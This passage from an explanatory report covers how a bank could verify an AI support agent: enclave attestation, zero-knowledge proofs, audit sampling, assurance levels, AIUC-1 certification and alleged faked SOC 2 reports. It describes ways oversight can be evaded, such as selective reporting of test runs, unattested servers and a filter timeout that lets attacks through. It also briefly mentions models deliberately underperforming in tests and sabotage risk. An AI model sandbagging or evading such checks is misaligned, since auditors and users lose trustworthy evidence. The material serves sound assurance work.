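3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of encryption keys.
4. The outsider sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the software hashes, the temporary public key and the random number.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number shows that the report is new.
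6. If everything matches, the outsider encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

The hashes in step 5 are useful only if the outsider knows which software they identify. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code and get a file with the same hash. Someone also has to read that code. If it allowed remote login, for example, an administrator could change the software after the chip had signed the report.

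### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions out of the developer's training data. Both check the enclave's attestation and send their encrypted material to the enclave, which runs the test and produces a single score. The enclave then publishes an attestation in a public log, linking the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions.

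The protocol also covers use of the model after the test. When a customer requests the model, an enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the published result. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise it returns each answer with an attestation that links the answer to the audited model. The bank would then know that the tested weights had produced a particular reply, which statistical tests can't establish for a closed model.

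The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave, and with a higher-precision version on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs language models.

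| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion say 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with four ordinary cores outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected the total overhead to fall to perhaps five times with enclaves that include a GPU.

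The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU, which could also take longer inputs. The protocol can prove that a compressed model was made from a particular full one, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor's results from testing the compressed version may therefore not hold for the full model.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. The auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from several makers, so that readers could choose which attestation to believe. But the weights or questions could leak from each additional enclave.

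### Enclave trials with AI developers

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the very small test, which ran on an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support enclaves. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset.

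The two organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and run it, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The trial therefore mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. Neither risked any secrets, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting real confidential material.

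Google DeepMind went further in a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* on 27 August. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, in an H100 enclave. The prompts came from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and the enclave was meant to hide the prompts from Google.

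Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model, and that code could in theory have copied the prompts out of the enclave. The intended solution is to have software confirm that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. Google's code still relied on proprietary functions that nobody could check this way, and AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement.

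Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation was weaker than the design requires. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. An enclave is also supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against them. Here Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google much more than it would have had to trust a neutral host.

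The pilot is good evidence that a large developer will put a commercial model into such an arrangement, but weaker evidence that the arrangement would stop a developer determined to read the prompts. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined. But interest is spreading. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and Anthropic is researching enclaves to protect its weights and its users' data.

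### Overheads and weaknesses of protected hardware

GPU enclaves are fast enough for everyday use, at least for small models. Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one H100 with and without enclave protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
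| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The 3% figure matters most to a busy provider, which charges by the token. A bank customer would not notice an extra 11 milliseconds. But the largest models need many GPUs with encrypted connections between them, and these results do not show how much overhead that would add. Trask and colleagues give an overhead below 5% for the Gemini pilot, but they took this figure from NVIDIA rather than measuring it.

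Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of enclaves by observing side effects of the computation or tampering with the hardware. Manufacturers respond with new firmware, so the bank should reject attestations from chips running outdated firmware.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in an enclave system for WhatsApp's AI features, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code without changing the measured hash.

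Finding such mistakes takes skilled people a long time. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing personal data in protected hardware (NCC Group, 2025). The bank is unlikely to commission a similar review for one chatbot, so it would have to rely on reviews the provider had paid for.

### Can a provider prove a result without showing the weights?

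With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a result, and the bank doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them, then runs the model on public test data and attaches a proof to the results. Anyone can check that the model with those weights achieved the stated score.

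*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main parts of such a proof. The prover first expresses the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. Much of the calculation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up its terms. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

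In a small example of sumcheck, the provider claims that the four values of g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 11. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true.

1. The provider adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends s(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, and calculates s(4) = 23. The provider now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
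3. The provider sends t(y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10, and checks that t(10) and g(4, 10) are both 78.

If the provider had claimed a total of 12, it would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value for almost any random x. The provider then has to defend another false sum, and the verifier almost certainly exposes it in the last step. Real systems choose x from so many numbers that a cheating provider has practically no chance of passing. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

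In a real proof, the verifier doesn't have the weights, so it can't calculate g in the last step. Instead, the provider uses the commitment to prove the value of g. The messages also reveal a little about the numbers in the sum, so a zero-knowledge system has to hide those numbers with random values.

### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Proofs have become much faster since 2024. However, Xia and colleagues warn that published times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, number formats and input lengths differ. The table's times for zkLLM and zkLLMPoT come from their review, the time for zkPyTorch from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the times for Sable and FlashProve from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

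| System | Parameters in the model | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | A 2,048-token input | 803 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | Main operations of a 512-token audit | 131 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion used per token | 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

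The zkLLMPoT time is an estimate, calculated by adding up the times of individual operations run on artificial data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the time for making commitments separately.

Sable ran on a single GPU, and each proof cost about 6.4 cents. If each of the support firm's 400 nightly attacks filled 4,096 tokens, proving all of them would take a little over ten hours and cost about $26. The bank could reasonably ask for this occasionally, but not for every customer's conversation, since a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

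Sable's proof applies to a modified version of the model. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines, so Sable replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic. The two versions agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The proof would therefore cover the model customers use only if the provider served them the whole-number version.

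Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg designed the system for open-weight models and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. At 400 proofs a night, the provider would reach that number in 50 nights.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. By default, however, each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the input. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which many services use to vary their answers.

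Other researchers save time by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider builds a Merkle tree over the model's intermediate values and reveals a few of them for checking. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388.3 seconds for Llama-2-7B. But the provider also has to reveal some of the model's weights each time.

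*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the model's layers and includes a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. If a provider had altered one layer of that model and the verifier chose eight at random, the check would miss the change 90% of the time. Substituting a cheaper model would alter nearly every layer and would be much easier to catch.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that zero-knowledge proofs of inference still needed research and development. None of the four vendors it examined offered them, and it estimated that they cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable. This is still a fair description of proving every answer, but Solberg's figures from November suggest that proving a few hundred test answers is now affordable.

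### Selective reporting and untested models

Suppose the agent's true attack success rate is 3%, above the firm's 2% limit, and the firm runs 400 independent attacks in an enclave. There is about a 15% chance that eight or fewer succeed, which would count as a pass. If the firm repeats the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is about 80%. The processor would sign all ten results correctly, but the firm could send the bank only the best one, and a zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this.

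The firm could make this harder by recording the start of every run in a public log, where a run without a result would stand out. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, so the bank should treat an interrupted run as a failure unless the firm has a good explanation. The firm could still rehearse the attacks outside the enclave, unless an outsider wrote them and kept them secret.

These methods also cannot show that the test was good. If all 400 messages were polite requests that any filter would catch, the firm could produce a valid proof of a 0% result, but the result would be meaningless.

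The provider may also be running models other than the tested one. It could run one attested server beside nine ordinary ones and send the bank's customers to any of them. The bank can require an attestation for every connection, but this covers only its own traffic, not the models the provider uses internally. An attestation from the provider would also leave out the firm's filters and tools, which run on other machines. Brundage and colleagues concede that no audit can yet rule out serious deception by a whole company.

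The bank should start with the cheapest methods and ask the firm for a daily signed log root. It could then ask whether the model provider offers attestation, and wait to use zero-knowledge proofs until a provider sells them.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the bank must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one the key's owner signed | The owner, to protect the key | Negligible | Routine |
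| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | The time-stamping authority | Negligible | Routine |
| Merkle-tree log | No logged entry has changed or disappeared | Witnesses, or other readers who compare roots | Low | Routine for website certificates |
| Signed model and build records | Who signed the model, and which steps they recorded | The signers, and the signing and build services | Low | Established for software, newer for AI models |
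| Enclave with attestation | Which software and weights ran on a protected machine | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | 3% to 16% in one small test, plus expert review | Pilots with AI developers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the result | The designers of the proof system and its software | Many times the cost of running the model | Research |

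## What outside auditors examine and how sure they can be

Signed logs and hardware attestations can show that nobody has altered a record or swapped a model, but someone still has to judge whether the records support the firm's claims. Suppose the bank wants an outside audit before it lets the agent refund fees. The firm hires an auditor to examine three claims about January to June: every customer message passed through the filter, at most 2% of the attacks in the standard test succeeded, and staff fixed high-severity findings within 30 days.

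### An audit of the support agent

The auditor and the firm first agree on a scope, which names the agent, its model versions, tools and data sources, and the period. The firm wants to cover only the bank's agent. The auditor adds the internal version that the firm's staff use, because it can open any customer's record and an attacker who reached it would not have to get past the filter. This avoids what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating the result as typical.

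The auditor then collects evidence in five ways.

| Procedure | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the engineer on call what happens if the filter crashes | Whether the answer is right |
| Inspection | Read the filter's settings, change approvals and test logs | Whether the records are true |
| Observation | Watch staff release a new version | What staff do when nobody is watching |
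| Repeating the firm's tests | Run the 400 attacks again with the saved settings | Whether the attacks were any good |
| Independent tests | Write new attacks, and stop the filter on a test copy | What other attacks would find |

An engineer tells an auditor that an AI agent stops replying if its filter crashes. But the settings file shows that the agent waits two seconds for the filter and then replies without it. When the auditor stops the filter on a test copy, the agent answers an attack message. The logs show that the filter timed out in 1,900 conversations in May, out of about 500,000 in the half-year. The engineer had answered honestly but did not know that a colleague had changed the setting in February without telling anyone. An auditor who relied only on interviews would have recorded that the control worked.

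When the auditor repeats the 400 attacks, seven succeed (1.75%). The firm had reported six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 12 of the auditor's own 300 attacks succeed (4%). The firm's claim about its standard test is true, but the test probably makes the agent look more resistant than it is.

Auditors can now follow published instructions for this kind of work. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud services and AI, has issued separate manuals for different kinds of AI company. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is the one that fits the support firm. To check how a company develops software, the auditor interviews engineering and security leads, reads the development policy, and asks for examples of the policy in use, such as attack-test logs and approvals for AI-related releases. To check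 remediation, the auditor traces each finding to a plan with timestamps, an owner and evidence that someone completed the work. For the forged letter, the auditor would follow the record from the researcher's email to the retest.

The firm sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. In the final version, the auditor confirms the claims about the standard test and the 30-day deadline and rejects the claim about the filter. The firm changes the setting, and the auditor repeats the test and adds the result to the report. The bank learns more from this report than it would from a favourable one by an auditor who had only read policies.

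### How many records to sample

A program can check all 500,000 conversations to see whether the filter ran. Other questions need a person's judgment, such as whether the manager who approved a change had seen the test results. Nobody will read every approval, so the auditor takes a random sample.

If 5% of the records are defective, the chance that a random record is sound is 0.95, and the chance that 59 random records are all sound is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who examines 59 random records and finds no defect can therefore reject a defect rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. With 58 records, the chance is 5.1%, which is just over the 5% limit. If the full list of records is short, the auditor can examine slightly fewer, such as 51 from a list of 200.

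If the sample contains one defect, the auditor needs 93 records to reject the same defect rate, and if it contains two, 124. The auditor should choose the sample size and the permitted number of defects beforehand, because someone who keeps enlarging the sample after each defect will pass bad records more than 5% of the time. As with clean retries of an attack, a stricter limit takes far more work, and rejecting a defect rate of 1% takes 299 records with no defects.

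An auditor who samples 59 records would find no defects 30% of the time even if 2% of all the records were defective, so a clean sample does not prove that the records are perfect. The method also gives every defect the same weight, although one unapproved change to the account check could do more harm than ten missing signatures. Auditors therefore pick some additional records deliberately, such as emergency changes and severity ratings that someone lowered just before a deadline. These do not count toward the 59, which must be chosen at random.

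### Checking that the list is complete

The calculation assumes that the auditor could have picked any record. Suppose the firm supplies a list of 240 changes to the agent, and all 59 in the sample have proper approvals. But the deployment system, which installs new versions on the servers, has logged 265 changes. The other 25 were emergency fixes that engineers made at night without approval. The true defect rate is at least 25 in 265, or 9.4%, even though the auditor's sample seemed to rule out a rate of 5% or more.

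The auditor should therefore compare the list with a source that the people who wrote it don't control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) places this step before sampling. The auditor obtains an inventory of the models the company developed or changed during the period and checks it against training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The guidelines then call for a "representative sample" but don't specify its size.

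The model provider's invoices would be a good check on the support firm's logs, because the firm could not easily alter the invoices. If the provider billed for 1.1 million requests and the logs contain 900,000, the firm may be running an agent that it left out of the scope.

### What each kind of access makes checkable

An auditor with black-box access can send messages to a system and read its answers. The auditor can then measure an attack success rate, given permission to send thousands of messages without the provider slowing or blocking them. Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum. The auditor can't tell from it why an attack failed or how close the attack came to succeeding.

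Access to internals starts with seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token and the reasoning it writes before answering, and being able to turn the filters on and off. Suppose 1.5% of attacks succeed with the firm's filter on and 40% with it off. The bank then knows that the filter stops nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that those 1,900 unfiltered conversations were a serious lapse. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing AI developers' models without safeguards to find out how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail.

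Deeper access includes the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while answering. Auditors can use these to look for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly in a test. If they can also train the model further, they can check whether brief training brings out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions missed.

To find out whether managers ignored a failed test, an auditor needs decision logs, incident reports and private interviews with staff, because access to the model won't reveal it. Records of computing use can also expose a model that nobody mentioned. If a developer's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours and its known projects account for 82 million, the auditor should ask about the other 18 million. The gap may be due to poor bookkeeping, but it could also include an undisclosed training run.

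The support firm can give an auditor access to its prompt, filters, tools and records, but not to the provider's weights or staff. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company builds on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), an audit of that company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access and methods. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the last column gives their judgment at the time.

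| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with visible reasoning, token probabilities and a filter switch; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals; sample logs; safety documents and past incidents; interviews in several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
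| AAL-3, high | Weights, training data and all relevant staff, systems and decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. Each level supports a different kind of conclusion.

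| Level | What it can detect | What it can miss | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure |
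| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

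At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own statements for anything outside the tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. AAL-3 auditors can examine any part of the company, but they still assume that their monitoring tools work. AAL-4 is meant to work even when a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Its methods include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and it could be used to check an AI agreement between the United States and China.

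The lists of what each level can detect are reasoned expectations, not measurements. For example, nobody has shown how often an AAL-2 audit catches selective reporting. A developer could test this by planting a few known faults, with its board's approval, and counting how many the auditors find.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI reach at least AAL-1, and that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and each assessment covered a single point in time. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

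AVERI's enclave test of a Gemini model would not count as AAL-2 either. It only ran prompts through a single model, while AAL-2 requires months of reviewing a company's records and interviewing its staff. If the support firm's provider offers an outside assessment, the bank should assume it is AAL-1 or below unless the report describes that kind of work.

At these prices, a single customer probably shouldn't pay for such an audit alone. The support agent's expected losses in the worst case considered earlier were $100,000 a year, so a $300,000 audit would make little sense for this one contract. An audit of the model provider could serve thousands of customers at once.

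### The cost of deep access

Giving auditors deep access creates security risks. An auditor who copies the firm's filter rules to a laptop gives thieves another place to steal them from, and a leak of model weights would be far worse. Some sharing may also be illegal, because privacy law restricts who can see certain data and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some technical information. AI companies that use the same auditor may worry that their secrets will reach a competitor.

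*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the burden of different reviews. The paper is about auditors who work for the company and report to its board, but outside auditors would face most of the same costs. The researchers rate reviews of a model's behaviour high on cost and on disruption to releases, and expect the results to go out of date fastest. They rate reviews of surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, medium on cost, disruption and how quickly results go out of date. Governance reviews are the cheapest and their results stay current longest, but they provide the least direct evidence about what a model can do. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

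Delay is a particular problem for AAL-2. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A four-month audit could therefore end after the company has replaced the model. The auditor can reduce the delay by examining governance and security in advance, leaving only the new model's behaviour to test before release.

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the risk of leaks, many of them borrowed from company mergers and other confidential work. Most of these methods also restrict what the auditor can discover.

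| Measure | How it works | Drawback for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Many auditors see policies, and only a few see logs or weights | Few people can check the most important evidence |
| Clean room | Auditors study secrets in an isolated room or computer system and take out only their conclusions | Work is slower, and outside tools may not be available |
| Separate teams | Each team sees one part of the company | A team may miss how two weaknesses combine |
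| Limits on time and queries | Accounts expire, and the system caps the number of requests | Attack tests may need thousands of requests |
| AI summaries | A program summarises documents that the company won't share | The auditor has to trust the summary |

Secure enclaves can protect both an auditor's prompts and the company's weights, but not interviews or meeting notes. To protect those, companies rely on monitored laptops, on-site work and confidentiality agreements with penalties.

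If the company still refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. For example, if the support firm would not show its change approvals, the auditor should report that the claim about them is unsupported. Otherwise, the firm could get a better report by hiding weak evidence.

### AIUC-1 and the AICPA

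The support firm is more likely to buy a certificate designed for products like its own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, which are outside the usual scope of SOC 2.

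An accredited auditor reviews the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year, so each audit in effect supports the certificate for 12 months. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of their controls, particularly those on governance and data security. AIUC carries out the technical tests itself. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that these tests include thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents and run at least every three months.

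AIUC-1 suits the support agent much better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone, because its testers attack the agent itself. An auditor who checked the filter's settings could find the two-second timeout, and an attack test could find the forged letter. But if the provider changes the model the day after a quarterly test, the next test could be almost three months away, so the bank would still need the firm's nightly results.

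KPMG, which had its own AI agent certified, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certificate holders. Auditing capacity is also growing. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

Zeltser, a security executive, considers the AIUC-1 certificate useful evidence but sees several limits. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A company can meet some requirements on safety and social effects with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, and buyers have to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, a conflict of interest that buyers should weigh.

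The bank should ask for the attack success rates behind the certificate, along with the number of attempts and the model version. "Thousands of scenarios" could mean 3,000 different attacks, or it could mean 100 attacks each worded in 30 slightly different ways, and the second would be much weaker evidence.

On 19 October 2026, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, had launched a joint certification. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1.

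Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because a SOC 2 auditor can examine how the support firm controls access to its servers, while AIUC-1 adds test attacks on the agent. Calling the pair "comprehensive" may overstate what it covers, though. A SOC 2 report can leave out a supplier's controls, so the bank would still have to check whether the model provider is in scope.

The partnership also fits poorly with the institute's earlier advice to the US government. AICPA (2025) said that reputable assurance relies on standards that accredited bodies develop through an open process with public comment. AIUC developed its standard with a consortium of security leaders and outside contributors, but the standard's status rests on the company's own authority. The SOC 2 criteria are also being revised, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports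 that the public can comment on the new draft until 15 January 2027.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines and registry

The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines accompany its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for AI systems. For each safeguard, they list what an auditor should look for. To check how the support firm screens incoming messages, for example, an auditor would confirm that the firm has a working filter, that red teams regularly test the filter with attacks in several languages and formats, and that their findings lead to improvements. Following the guidelines doesn't by itself earn a company a certificate.

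The guidelines are broad and detailed, but they leave much to the auditor's judgment. They require metrics and regular tests for the input filter without setting an acceptable success rate, so two auditors could follow them and reach different conclusions about a filter that stops 95% of attacks. The separate manuals for model and application providers are more clearly useful to the bank, because they help it see whether the firm or the provider should supply missing evidence.

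The alliance also runs the Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers and their security and privacy controls. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In June, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark is not an independent endorsement, because the alliance contributes to AIUC-1.

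| Source | What the bank gets | What the bank should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate | Evidence of an annual audit and quarterly attack tests | Which agent and version, and the latest success rates |
| Joint AICPA offering | AIUC-1 combined with an examination of the company's wider controls | Whether the scope includes the model provider |
| AI Controls Matrix guidelines | A detailed list of questions for an auditor | Which limits and sample sizes the auditor chose |
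| STAR Registry | A public place to look up a company's controls and certificates | Who checked each entry, and when |

The bank can use the registry to list possible suppliers, but to choose between them it needs the reports that the marks are based on.

### A prototype assurance process

Few methods for auditing AI come with evidence that they work in practice. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype and tried it on two real systems. They distinguish an audit, which they associate with checking results after deployment, from assurance, which also covers how the system was built and aims to improve it throughout its life.

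Their prototype has four parts. A table lists who should be responsible for each stage of the system's life, from deciding on its purpose to monitoring it in use. An interview guide has questions for each group, including leaders, developers, users and people the system affects. A scoring guide, called a maturity matrix, describes good practice at each stage and covers both the process and its results. A report template, modelled on business accounting, includes recommendations for improvement.

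The researchers applied the prototype to a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the process was sound and comprehensive, could work in different organisations, and found problems specific to each system.

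This evidence is encouraging but early. Kim and colleagues applied their own method, so the cases don't show whether another auditor would find the same problems or give the same scores. The six experts judged how useful the process seemed without running it themselves. The researchers also did not test whether better scores lead to better systems, and they call for larger and longer studies.

Neither system was an agent that strangers could attack through a chat window. An auditor of the support agent could reuse the interview guide and the table of responsibilities, which might have revealed that nobody had to approve the February timeout change. The auditor would still need attack tests and a complete list of releases.

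Kim and colleagues also found that assurance needs to be flexible and that its timing matters. Problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix early in development. If the support firm had brought in an auditor before connecting the agent to account records, responding to a warning about the filter might have taken an afternoon. By June, the firm had to review 1,900 conversations for leaked records.

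## Who checks the auditors, and how evidence is faked

An audit helps the bank only if the auditor did the work the report describes. In March 2026, customers of Delve, a compliance software startup, alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports came from a template that already contained the auditor's conclusions. Delve denies this. Parts of the dispute are unresolved, but the leaked files make it possible to trace where false evidence could enter an audit and who could have noticed it.

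### The leaked reports

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its software gathers the records companies need for SOC 2 and similar audits.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. Some of these customers compared notes and published their findings in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They analysed 575 leaked files, 494 of which were SOC 2 reports.

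The best-known figure from this analysis is 493 out of 494, the share of reports in which DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on staff devices. This is weak evidence of fraud, because companies that adopt the same controls may well describe them in the same words. Some accounts misreport the figure. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, an article by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, describes 493 reports as near-identical.

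The auditor's conclusions are much harder to explain. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, even though the customer's company description, network diagram and signature were still blank. The auditor can't have examined the system before writing these conclusions, because the customer had not yet described it.

All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of operation, also gave the same reasons for not testing four controls: the company had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer during the period. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in its three-month period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. For the cyber insurance control, every report gave a conclusion about incidents instead of insurance.

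DeepDelver also describes ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment with ten standard risks. When one company forgot to enrol some employees before the audit period, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptops as passed.

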